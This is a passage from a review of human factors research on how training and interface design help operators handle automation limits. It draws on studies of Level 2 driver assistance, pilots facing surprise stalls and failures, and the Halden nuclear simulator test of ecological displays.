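A display gives operators information they would otherwise have to recall, but they still have to notice it and keep it in mind while they act. Acute stress tends to narrow attention to whatever seems most urgent, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) consider this effect in submarine crews who monitor a security display, in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. A sailor whose attention has narrowed may never see a genuine alert at the edge of the screen, and nothing in the sailor's behaviour would show that the alert had been missed. Similarly, a driver staring at the brake lights ahead could miss a symbol on the dashboard.

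Simultaneous alarms also compete for working memory. If a person can hold about four items, six alarms are too many to keep in mind while looking for their common cause. Conklin and colleagues cite research on intensive care units, where nurses face as many as 350 alarms per bed each day. They also cite a survey of computer security teams, who receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with two-thirds of them. People who work with so many alarms learn to ignore whole types of them.

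Conklin and colleagues propose holding back low-value alerts when a submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, suggest that the crew is busy. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that it is risky because a crew is often busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage. The system would therefore have to identify correctly which alerts can wait.

Chen and colleagues' false stall alarm provides some evidence that an alarm can itself impair pilots' performance. The pilots did not have to act on it, yet they responded to the digits more slowly for as long as the researchers measured, whereas the effect of the lightning strike soon passed. The researchers suggest that the continuing noise was responsible. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference from a normal take-off was not significant once they had allowed for startle and surprise.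 Still, false stall warnings are a real hazard, and they sounded in both fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

Shields and colleagues found no difference in how much stress impaired performance on recall and recognition tests. Recognising something may still be easier than recalling it in general, as those who favour interface design often assume. The finding gives designers a reason not to rely on a symbol whose meaning drivers learned long ago, although recognising a word from a list is only loosely comparable to reading a dashboard.

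Displays differ considerably in how much they require people to remember. The table runs from the most demanding form to the least.

| Form of display | What the operator has to remember |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled chime or light | Which limit it refers to and what to do about it |
| Spoken message, given once | What the limit means, and the message itself until the operator has acted |
| Symbol that turns grey | What the change of colour means |
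| Shape with the limit marked on it | What the shape represents |
| Written instruction that stays on the screen | Almost nothing |

An instruction such as "Brake now" relies least on memory, but designers can write one only for a situation they have anticipated, and operators cannot use it to check whether the system is right. A shape with the limit marked on it relies slightly more on memory but also shows how the situation is changing. Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape also grows like an approaching obstacle, which helps because drivers brake for a rapidly growing object almost automatically, even when mentally distracted. Such distraction does more harm to decisions that need deliberate thought, such as those at junctions.

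This ranking is based on what is known about memory, not on a direct comparison under stress. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues' results with very short glances are encouraging, but their participants were not frightened or even driving. The position of a display matters as well as its form. Landman and colleagues' pilots were looking away from the main display when the stall began, so even a perfect picture there would not have helped them at first. A sound could have drawn their eyes back, unless several were sounding at once.

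### Overlearning and stress exposure training

Advocates of training can reply that people fail under stress because they practised too little, or only in calm conditions. Overlearning means continuing to practise a response after getting it right, until it needs hardly any thought. In stress exposure training, learners master a skill in calm conditions and then practise it as trainers add noise, time pressure or simulated danger. Both methods should reduce the demand on working memory, and the meta-analysis found that stress had little effect when that demand was low.

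Landman and colleagues' pilots repeated the last practice stall until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average, and then stopped. They did not overlearn the recovery, which would have required more practice after that point. The experiment shows that a short practice session does not protect people against surprise, but it did not test whether a long one would.

Experience did seem to protect Chen and colleagues' pilots. Those with more flight hours slowed down less after an event, with a correlation of -0.60 between hours and extra reaction time. This strong association does not show that practice was the cause, because the experienced pilots were also older, and pilots who cope badly with emergencies may be less likely to stay in the job. Chen and colleagues recommend exposure-based training, but they did not train anyone to handle startle in their experiment.

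Shields and colleagues' meta-analysis provides more detailed, though indirect, evidence about learning under stress. Its results depend on where the stress comes from and when it happens:

- When people learned material that was part of the stressful situation while it was happening, stress improved their later memory, with an estimated effect of 0.59 under the most favourable conditions.
- When the material was unrelated and people learned it about 35 minutes after the stress began, stress impaired their memory, with an estimated effect of -0.47.
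- Stress soon after learning improved memory by 0.38 if it happened in the same surroundings. In different surroundings, the benefit disappeared.

This suggests that the stress in training should come from the limit itself, such as a simulated ACC that fails to slow for a stopped car. Frightening learners with something unrelated before the lesson would probably make them remember less. But these figures measure how well people remember material learned around a stressful event. They do not show whether such training helps people act correctly in a later emergency, which is the main purpose of stress exposure training.

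A comparison by Landman (2023) comes closer to that purpose. Pilots practised stall recovery in a moving simulator. Some brought on the stall and felt it develop before recovering, while others started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a later test with a surprise stall, pilots who had felt the stall develop pushed the nose down less aggressively but experienced more time pressure. They were somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference narrowly missed significance. Landman concluded that feeling a stall develop is useful, even though it delays the prescribed recovery. The equivalent for automation would be to let learners watch ACC approach its braking limit instead of starting each exercise at the moment it fails.

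For airline pilots, Landman and colleagues recommend making simulator sessions less predictable. For drivers, who rarely have such sessions, Beggiato and colleagues suggest cheaper periodic reminders, from the car or a tutoring system, of limits they have not encountered. A pre-trip message that ACC may not detect stopped vehicles could keep drivers from forgetting this limit. It would be less help to a driver who remembers the limit but, after months of uneventful driving, does not expect to encounter it that day.

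## Which method covers unanticipated situations

A reminder before a trip can mention only limits already identified. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) argues that "if this happens, do that" checklists will eventually prove insufficient in aviation, because advanced aircraft can get into more states than anyone can search through. The 41 limits in DeGuzman and Donmez's limitation-focused video can combine into 820 pairs, and a machine with only 20 parts, each of which either works or doesn't, has more than a million possible states. No list can cover all of these, so it matters how each method handles an unlisted limit.

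### Three groups of limits

Designers know about some limits and have given the system a way to sense them. One example is the braking limit of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which the system can detect because it measures its own braking and the closing gap.

Designers know about other limits that the system cannot detect when they arise. For example, the radar ignores stationary objects, so the system has no signal that a stopped car is ahead.

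Nobody can list the remaining limits in advance, but two incidents reported to NHTSA suggest what they might look like. Cars with driver assistance suddenly left their lanes on quiet highways, and nothing in the reports about the traffic or the surroundings explains why.

A limit can change groups, for example when engineers add a sensor or when an accident investigation reveals a limit that nobody had thought of. The groups also reflect what designers know, which is often more than drivers know. When a manual leaves out ACC's limited braking power, as several of those DeGuzman checked did, that limit is effectively unforeseen for the driver.

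| Group and example | Lesson | Warning | Continuous display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and sensed: ACC reaches its braking limit | Can explain the limit, but the driver still has to judge distance and speed | Can sound when ACC reaches the limit | Can show the margin shrinking beforehand |
| Known but unsensed: the radar ignores a stationary car | Can tell the driver what to look for | Stays silent | Can show that ACC is following nothing, which the driver has to compare with the road |
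| Unforeseen: the car leaves its lane for no visible reason | Can offer only general principles | Sounds only if the problem triggers an alarm meant for something else | Helps only if the problem disturbs something on the display |

Rain doesn't fit neatly into one group, because a car can measure how hard it is raining but not determine whether the rain is hiding a particular vehicle.

The example of the stationary car shows how much time each method can give a driver. Suppose a driver travelling at 55 mph with ACC on can see a stopped queue from 250 m away. Braking at 0.75 g, the car needs about 41 m to stop. The table gives the time left to start braking, depending on what alerts the driver.

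| What alerts the driver | Distance from the queue | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing stopped cars and remembering that ACC ignores them | 250 m | 8.5 s |
| Seeing no car on the ACC display where there should be one | 172 m | 5.3 s |
| Noticing that ACC has not braked | 110 m | 2.8 s |
| A warning | Never sounds | None |

The 172 m figure for the display assumes Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape, which appears only when the car ahead is less than 7 s away. Beyond that distance, an empty screen is normal, so the driver can't infer anything from it. The 110 m figure is the distance an ACC limited to 0.28 g needs to stop, so if it had detected the queue, it would be braking as hard as it could by then. A real ACC would probably start braking sooner, and an attentive driver might notice the lack of braking sooner.

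The lesson gives the driver the most time to respond, but only if the driver recalls it. The driver may also fail to check the display, because it looks the same as it does on an empty road.

### Cues that come before a limit and cues of the limit itself

A 2025 taxonomy of Level 2 limits distinguishes two kinds of cue that a driver might notice. Precursor cues, such as fog, darkness or broken lane lines, appear before the system reaches a limit. Limitation cues appear once the limit starts to affect the car, which may steer erratically, lose traction or fail to brake when it should. In the queue example, the stopped cars are a precursor cue and the lack of braking is a limitation cue.

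The taxonomy also sorts the limits by whether the problem came from the environment or from other traffic, whether it affected how the system perceived and planned or how it controlled the car, and whether something outside the system blocked it or its own processing fell short. These three distinctions give eight types. Dense fog that hides a level crossing gate from the sensors is one, and an icy road that stops the car from braking properly is another.

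Precursor cues suit training because an instructor can describe fog or broken lane lines in advance. Designers can also build some of them into the interface, for instance by showing the driver that the lane markings have become unclear. But each precursor cue relates to particular limits, so it helps only if someone has already made the connection. Limitation cues are much more general. A driver who sees the car weaving should take over whether the cause is worn paint, a software fault or something no engineer has considered. These cues therefore offer some protection against unforeseen limits, but they arrive late, and a cue such as the car failing to brake is easy to miss.

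The taxonomy's developers tried it on 36 Tesla crash reports and 20 incidents reported to NHTSA. In 64% of the Tesla cases, the system detected other road users but had a problem interpreting them. For example, it might detect a large lorry crossing the road but not classify it as an obstacle. The largest group of NHTSA cases (35%) involved environmental conditions that kept the system from perceiving something, such as an animal that appeared unexpectedly.

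These percentages are weak evidence of how common each type is on the road. One researcher classified the cases with the help of AI tools, and the analysis excluded reports that did not describe the limit in enough detail, which favours limits that somebody could explain afterwards. Even so, neither of the two unexplained lane departures fitted any of the eight types. The developers expect phantom braking, in which a car brakes without an apparent hazard, to be similarly hard to classify.

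### The Halden nuclear experiment

Ecological interface design (EID), which displays the physical constraints on a system, has the most direct claim to cover unforeseen limits. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the best test with professional operators. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, six licensed crews ran a full simulation of the boiling water reactor where they worked.

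Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operators. They used three types of display:

- Traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes, valves and readings.
- Advanced displays kept the diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
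- Ecological displays followed the EID method. Where they did not cover part of the plant, operators could call up the traditional displays.

The alarms were the same with all three. Lau and Jamieson describe the condenser design in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*. The condenser turns steam from the turbines back into water, and its ecological display shows the mass and energy flowing in and out.

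A simplified example shows why that might help with a fault nobody foresaw. Suppose 100 kg of steam enters the condenser every second and only 97 kg of water leaves, while the amount inside stays constant. Three kilograms a second are going somewhere they should not. The operator can see this without knowing whether the cause is a cracked pipe, a valve left open or something no procedure mentions, because mass is conserved whatever has broken. A water-level alarm would not sound, since the level has not changed.

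Each crew trained for six hours on the first day and had an hour's refresher on the second. They then worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in only three of the six. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for 5 to 10 minutes before the main alarms, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. Specialists had worked out the best responses beforehand, and an expert awarded up to three points for each item as the operators worked.

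The ecological displays helped turbine operators monitor the plant in the early phase of scenarios that procedures did not cover. In the other three combinations of scenario type and phase, the type of display made little difference. Lau and colleagues had expected this advantage in unfamiliar scenarios, which makes it more credible than a pattern found by searching the data. They had also expected the advantage to last once the crew began to deal with the problem, but it did not.

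The effect of the display on performance depended on both the kind of scenario and the phase. This three-way interaction is the evidence for the pattern. It was statistically significant (*F*(2, 9) = 6.08, *p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in performance (ω² = 0.12). The effect of the display also differed between the two phases when all scenarios were combined (*F*(2, 10.55) = 8.09, *p* < 0.01), but the display had no significant effect averaged over all scenarios and both phases (*p* = 0.41). All these analyses statistically controlled for workload, which the researchers considered a separate matter.

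The sample was very small. Each of the six crews used each display in only one scenario that procedures did not cover, so the main finding depends on 18 scores, six per display, each based on a few minutes of monitoring. A couple of unusually good or bad performances could have changed the result. Lau and colleagues also identified the advantage from a plot of the average scores, and the significant interaction does not by itself show that ecological displays beat advanced ones in those minutes. The expert who scored the operators could presumably also see which display they were using.

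The advantage disappeared later, perhaps because once operators understood a problem, much of the remaining work was carrying out a plan, which involves less reasoning. Another possible reason is that the ecological displays used the same controls as the traditional ones, so they offered no new way to act. If these explanations are right, a display that helps people discover an unforeseen problem may do little to help them fix it. Early discovery is still valuable because it gives operators more time before a small deviation becomes serious.

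The team also measured situation awareness, the operators' grasp of what the plant was doing. One analysis again found an advantage for the ecological displays in scenarios that procedures did not cover, but none where procedures were available. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, assessed the experiment using three measures and concluded that operators new to the ecological displays had situation awareness comparable to that of operators using traditional ones. Kwok expected a benefit to come with more training and experience. The results are compatible if the advantage is confined to unfamiliar events, since an overall comparison could hide it. They also suggest that the advantage is not large or robust enough to appear in every analysis.

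An earlier experiment by Jamieson, with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator, also supported many of the laboratory findings in favour of EID. But large tests of this kind remain uncommon. In *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024) still found little documentation of how overview displays, which summarise a whole plant, affect human performance.

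### How displays miss a problem

The mass balance in the condenser example reveals the leak only if the plant measures both flows. If the outlet has no flowmeter, the designers could have the computer estimate the outflow by assuming that it equals the inflow. The display would then show 100 kg entering and 100 kg leaving despite the leak. It would look as complete as before, so an operator would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

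Reising (1999) examined this problem in a doctoral thesis supervised by Penelope Sanderson, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*. Most earlier experiments on EID had assumed that every reading the display needed would be available and reliable. Reising and Sanderson later compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either a full or a minimal set of sensors.

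People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and a full set of sensors. Removing sensors hurt performance more with the ecological display than with the conventional one. With the minimum set, people did slightly worse with the ecological display, though the difference was not significant. The advantage of ecological displays can therefore disappear when sensors are scarce, and anyone who wants the benefit seen at Halden may have to pay for extra sensors as well as new screens.

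A display is also limited by what its designer chose to include. Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape shows the relationship between two cars, one behind the other, and cannot represent a lorry crossing the road. Adding a way to show the lorry would not help if the display relied on the automation to identify obstacles and the automation did not classify the lorry as one. Showing the driver the raw sensor returns would avoid that problem but make the screen much more cluttered.

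So an ecological display can reveal an unforeseen fault if the fault disturbs a relationship that the designer chose to show and the sensors can measure. This is a real improvement on a warning, but it still leaves many unanticipated situations uncovered.

### Emergencies that do not come as rehearsed

Training has a similar weakness, because operators may learn to handle an event only in the form they practised. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary of their experiment from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

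The pilots knew the correct responses, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors. Geven thought standard drills omit a crucial step, learning to recognise an emergency in its many forms. In a predictable drill, the pilot already knows what is coming and only has to carry out the procedure.

Crews have also failed to recognise problems in service. An Air France Airbus A330 crashed in 2009 after it lost its airspeed data and stalled. At least 13 other crews flying A330s and A340s had also lost airspeed data when ice built up on the sensors. Four of those crews did not recognise the event, two took it for a different problem, and none connected it with the correct response. The event had been anticipated, since a correct response existed, but it was as unfamiliar to the crews as an unforeseen one.

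The drills that pilots repeat most often may also be a poor sample of the problems they will face. Crews rehearse engine failures during take-off, but according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, engine failures caused fewer than 4% of the take-offs abandoned at high speed in US safety records. A tyre failure was four times as likely as an engine failure. Engine failures may still deserve the practice if they are more dangerous or harder to handle, but a pilot who has rehearsed little else could easily expect an engine failure when something else has gone wrong.

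Training can even make it harder for operators to adapt. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, found that people trained on a simulated machine with backup instruments did not adapt as well as they could have when an instrument failed. One explanation they consider is that practice makes checking a particular instrument automatic, so people find it hard to switch to another, even one in plain view. This would also be a problem for ecological displays, because operators who have learned to rely on one may keep looking at it after its sensors have failed.

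### Varied practice

Casner advised practising emergencies in more than one way and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO tested that advice in 2018 with 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was largely unfamiliar to them, and learned to manage asymmetric thrust, where one engine pulls harder than the other and makes the aircraft turn and roll. With only one engine working, the controls cannot counteract the turn and roll below about 80 knots.

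All the pilots practised for about 30 minutes, making 14 short flights in which either an engine or the rudder failed. Ten knew in advance what would fail, and repeated the same type of failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed up the failures for this group and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which the engine failed. They explained each problem after the pilots' first attempt to deal with it, so both groups received much the same information.

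The main test combined two failures that the pilots had practised separately. One engine lost most of its power during take-off, and the rudder later became much less effective. The pilots then had to work out how to land with these failures, which they had not practised. They could keep their speed high or approach more steeply with little throttle. Reducing the imbalance between the engines also helped.

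| Result in the main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the working engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| How easy the failures were to understand (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice. Three of the pilots in the predictable group added power when they began to lose control of the roll, which made the imbalance worse. But the pilots with varied practice were no quicker to name the failures, so their advantage seems to have come from understanding what the failures would do to the aircraft. This differs a little from Geven's emphasis on recognition. The comparison of times is less reliable, though, because some pilots never named the failures.

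In another test in the same experiment, unrelated to thrust, the airspeed indicator showed a false and steadily falling speed from the moment the aircraft left the ground. Pilots in the varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem, compared with 136 seconds in the predictable group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that varied practice made pilots better at handling every kind of surprise.

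The researchers tested everyone soon after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until a pilot's next simulator session. They also changed how predictable and how varied the exercises were at the same time, so an airline could not tell from the results whether to surprise its pilots, vary the exercises or do both.

### Whether general principles transfer further than lists

The Delft experiment is good evidence that people can apply a principle to a situation they haven't been shown. The pilots with varied practice seem to have learned how thrust, speed and control depend on each other, and that carried over to a new combination of failures. A list of 14 practised flights would not have included the landing they had to make. Hockey and colleagues also found that people who had learned how a life support system works dealt with unfamiliar faults better than people who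 had learned procedures.

A principle also covers only a limited range of situations, though, and the one about asymmetric thrust did not help with a false airspeed reading. For ACC, a driver might learn that the system responds only to what its radar tracks and brakes only moderately. This principle covers a stopped car, debris on the road, a lorry crossing ahead and an emergency stop, but not a steering fault. A broader principle, such as "take over whenever the car is not doing what you would do", covers the steering fault as well, but it gives the driver no reason to act until something looks wrong. A broader principle usually gives less of the early notice that makes a specific lesson useful. DeGuzman's simulator study fits this pattern, since responsibility-focused training improved anticipation only of the kind of event shown in the video.

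Lists remain the better method for known limits that the system cannot sense and that people would not work out for themselves. Drivers can easily see a stopped car, so they have little reason to suspect that a radar will ignore it. Teaching people how a system works does not guarantee that they will draw the right inference, as the second AAA Foundation experiment showed when a vehicle hid the lane line. Trainers should therefore name such cases outright, preferably a few of the most dangerous, and vary how they present them so that learners do not tie the limit to one scene.

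For unforeseen limits, the evidence favours general principles over longer lists, and displays of physical relationships over more alarms. This evidence is stronger for trained professionals than for drivers. The Delft pilots had flown thousands of hours, and the Halden operators already understood their plant well enough to hold a licence. Someone who has just bought a car has far less knowledge for interpreting a principle or an unfamiliar display, and may need many examples to understand either.

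## Experiments that tested training and interface information together

Few researchers have varied the lesson and the display in the same experiment, which they would need to do to find out whether a lesson would help new owners read an unfamiliar display. Wang and colleagues review research on takeover requests separately from research on driver training, and most experiments vary either the training or the interface and hold the other constant. For example, Seppelt and Lee told all their drivers the braking limit of adaptive cruise control, and everyone in DeGuzman's simulator study had the same attention monitor.

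Sample size is another obstacle. The simplest joint experiment has four groups, who get the lesson, the display, both or neither. Researchers can test whether the lesson works by comparing the half of the participants who got it with the half who didn't. Testing whether it works better with the display requires comparing two differences between smaller groups, which doubles the standard error. With about 130 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a lesson that raises scores by half a standard deviation. They need about 500 to have the same chance of detecting that the display changes the lesson's effect by that much. The largest experiment described below had 80 participants.

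### When the car misses a vehicle

Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, varied both training and display design. They showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. The car's instrument display indicated what its Level 2 system was doing. Half the participants saw a simple layout and half a complex one. Half also received an introduction to the interface beforehand. After each video, participants answered questions about what had happened.

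The introduction helped people recognise when lane centering (which steers the car along the middle of its lane) had temporarily paused, and understand why. But neither the introduction nor the layout helped them notice that ACC had at first failed to detect a vehicle ahead, or understand why. Neither helped them recognise that ACC had detected a vehicle or adjusted the car's speed.

Mueller and colleagues' participants did not get better at comparing the display with the road when the display showed more information or when they were given an introduction to it, even though they had no driving to do. This is discouraging for silent failures, in which the system does not detect its own problem. The car can signal that lane centering has paused, but when adaptive cruise control misses a vehicle, the driver has to compare the display with the road.

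Training that has people practise comparing the display with the road might still work. The experiment did not test this, because its introduction explained the interface instead. People recognised the system's activity more accurately when they used the right parts of the display, and both the introduction and the layout affected which parts they used. Trainers could therefore teach people which parts to use.

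Ebadi (2020), in *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, tested displays and training one after the other. In the first experiment, 42 drivers used one of three dashboards in a simulated Level 2 car. The original dashboard gave no takeover request. The basic one added a request with a sound, and the advanced one also showed the shape of the road ahead and the objects the car had detected. Across three hazard situations, drivers took over an average of 1.5 seconds before the hazard with the original dashboard, 4.1 seconds with the basic one and 6.4 seconds with the advanced one.

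The drivers also approached an intersection where the car did not ask them to take over. Nobody with the original or basic dashboard took over, compared with about 36% of those with the advanced one. No hazard appeared, so this measured caution more than the ability to avoid a crash. Still, the advanced dashboard's picture of the road prompted some drivers to act without a request, while drivers who had received requests elsewhere from the basic dashboard did no better than those who had never received any.

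Ebadi concluded that training has to cover what the car cannot sense. The second experiment used a computer program in which learners make a mistake, receive an explanation and then try again. Drivers who completed it took over more successfully than drivers who had read information from a user manual or received unrelated training. Because the dashboards and the training were tested in separate experiments, it is unclear whether the advanced dashboard would have helped trained drivers. *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* (Roberts, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) examines the same training method.

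### Overall reliability and changing confidence

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared information about an automated aid that can be given in a briefing with information that exists only while the aid is running. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

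Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. If their first response to the ice did not work, they were more likely to reverse it. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An aid's overall accuracy is of limited use to a pilot. Suppose an aid recommends one of two responses. In the 60% of cases where the signs are clear, it is right 90% of the time. In the other cases it is right only 40% of the time, which makes it right 70% of the time overall. A pilot who knows only the overall figure does best by always following the aid. A pilot who can tell the cases apart can follow the aid in the clear ones and choose the other response in the rest, and will be right 78% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6).

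However, a single reliability figure is very limited training. A course could have taught the pilots which icing conditions tended to cause errors in the aid. McGuirl and Sarter's result therefore favours a display over a briefing that left those conditions out, but provides little evidence of how the display would compare with a good course.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches in icing conditions with no aid, a display of the aircraft's status, or a display that recommended an action. Accurate information from either display improved performance, but inaccurate information made it worse than it was with no aid, especially when the display recommended an action or conditions were unfamiliar.

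### When a briefing changes how people read a display

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) provides the clearest evidence that training and interface information affect each other. Forty-one students looked for a hidden military target in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second, and an aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present. Before the task, some students read that the aid was highly advanced, with superior test scores, while the others read that it was obsolete. The aid's displayed confidence matched the true odds for both groups.

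The description changed how students responded to the same number when the images were poor, but made no significant difference when the images were clear. The table shows the average number of times students reported a target in 24 trials.

| Confidence displayed | Trials with a target | Reports, "advanced" aid | Reports, "obsolete" aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
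| 25% | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

The difference at 25% was not significant, but at 50% and 75%, students who thought the aid was advanced reported more targets than there were. At 50%, they reported a target in 68% of the empty images, compared with 58% for the other group. An accurate display therefore did not cancel out a misleading briefing when people could not judge the image for themselves. Drivers in fog may be misled in the same way if a salesperson has praised the car. However, the experiment varied only a description, and identifying targets for an hour differs greatly from supervising a vehicle.

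### Adding a display to training

In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Feary, McCrobie and colleagues tested training and a new display with 27 pilots of the MD-11 airliner. They studied how the autoflight system behaves when it works as designed, including behaviour that surprises pilots.

The standard display showed how the system was controlling the aircraft, with words such as "PITCH" and "IDLE", but the pilot had to work out why. These two words covered more than three kinds of behaviour. In one, the aircraft has started down late and speeds up to return to its planned descent path. In another, the path is too steep, so the aircraft holds its speed until the path levels out. The new display labelled the first "LATE DESCENT" and the second "DESCENT OVERSPEED".

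One group used the standard display without extra training. A second group spent about one and a half to two hours on a computer tutorial the night before the test. A third group studied the same tutorial, illustrated with the new display, then flew with that display. Feary and colleagues paused the simulated flight eight times and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what would happen next.

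| Correct answers | Neither | Training | Training and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next reading on the display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Identifying the aircraft's current behaviour | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Describing the next stage of the flight | 79% | 77% | 83% |

On the first measure, pilots with both the training and the display did significantly better than either of the other groups. The gain from training alone was not significant. The pilots with the new display had the least experience on the MD-11, an average of 604 hours compared with 1,672 for the group with neither, so the comparison may understate the display's benefit. But they predicted readings from a different set of options, and the scoring counted one of their answers twice to make up for a missing item, so the percentages in the first row are not strictly comparable.

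Installing the new display meant changing the simulator's software and running an extra wire to the unit that controls its screens. The effort this takes may be another reason joint experiments are rare.

### A tutor in the car

Drivers can also learn through the interface while they are using the automation. Interest in this approach grew partly from disappointment with manuals. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019), in *Should I take over?*, showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car in city traffic. Half had received information about the car's functions and limits, similar to that in an owner's manual. Participants pressed a button when they thought the car could no longer handle the situation. The information did not appear to help them decide correctly.

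Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, gave drivers similar information in two ways. Nineteen people read a brochure for ten minutes before using a simulator. Another 19 had a digital tutor that spoke to them and projected pictures onto the windscreen.

The tutor introduced each automated function on an empty, straight road, where the driver had attention to spare. It then invited the driver to use the automation if that seemed safe. Before a relevant situation, such as fog, the tutor reminded the driver of the limit but did not say whether to take over. Afterwards, it explained whether the driver's choice had been right and why. Its messages were shorter when the traffic was more demanding.

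The tutor was active only in the first of three sessions. The second followed a ten-minute break, and the third took place two weeks later, when 11 people from each group returned. The table shows both kinds of error.

| Error | Group | First session | Second session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on when unsafe | Brochure | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| | Tutor | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Automation off when safe | Brochure | 38 | 16 | 7 |
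| | Tutor | 33 | 14 | 15 |

In the first session, drivers with the tutor left the automation on in unsafe situations about half as often. They also took over earlier. With fog ahead, they took over with an average of 11.3 seconds left before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds in the brochure group. Across all three sessions, the brochure group was more likely to rely on the automation wrongly. Two weeks later, however, drivers who had used the tutor switched the automation off unnecessarily about twice as often as the others.

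Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest an explanation from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how cautious they are. Their published counts allow a rough check using *d*′, the usual measure of discrimination. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here a hit is a necessary takeover, a false alarm is an unnecessary one, and a *d*′ of 0 means guessing.

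| Group | First session | Second session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Tutor | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

By the third session, practice had made the brochure group as good as the tutor group at telling safe situations from unsafe ones, but the tutor group was more cautious. These scores pool different people's decisions and don't account for a few missing runs, so small differences between them mean little. Extra caution may be worthwhile when a missed takeover ends in a crash, but it is also a form of disuse.

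Some of the tutor's early advantage must have come from its reminders, which arrived just as each limit became relevant and so were almost like warnings. The researchers also triggered the feedback by hand, knowing what was coming, whereas a real tutor would have to detect the situation itself. A real tutor would also teach only the drivers who used it, and participants in the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* were free to ignore the lessons in their car.

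### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | What researchers measured | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | 80 people watching videos | Introduction to the interface; simple or complex display | Recognising and explaining system activity | Introduction, for paused lane centering; neither, for a missed vehicle |
| Ebadi, first experiment | 42 drivers | Three dashboards | Takeovers before hazards | Takeover requests, and more so with road information |
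| Ebadi, second experiment | Drivers in three groups | Practice program, manual or unrelated training | Takeovers at limits | Practice program |
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | Overall reliability or updated confidence | Stalls, reversed decisions, estimates of accuracy | Updated confidence |
| *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* | 27 pilots | Type of display; accuracy of the aid; familiarity of the icing | Handling of icing | Either display, but only when accurate |
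| Spain and Bliss | 41 students | Description of the aid; displayed confidence; image quality | Reports of targets | Effect of confidence depended on the description when images were poor |
| Feary and colleagues | 27 airline pilots | Neither, training, or training and display | Understanding and prediction | Training and display together |
| Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) | 28 people watching videos | System information or none | Decisions to take over | No clear benefit from information |
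| Boelhouwer and colleagues (2020) | 38 drivers | Brochure or in-car tutor | Use of automation, timing of takeovers | Tutor at first; more unnecessary takeovers later |

### Whether the effects add up

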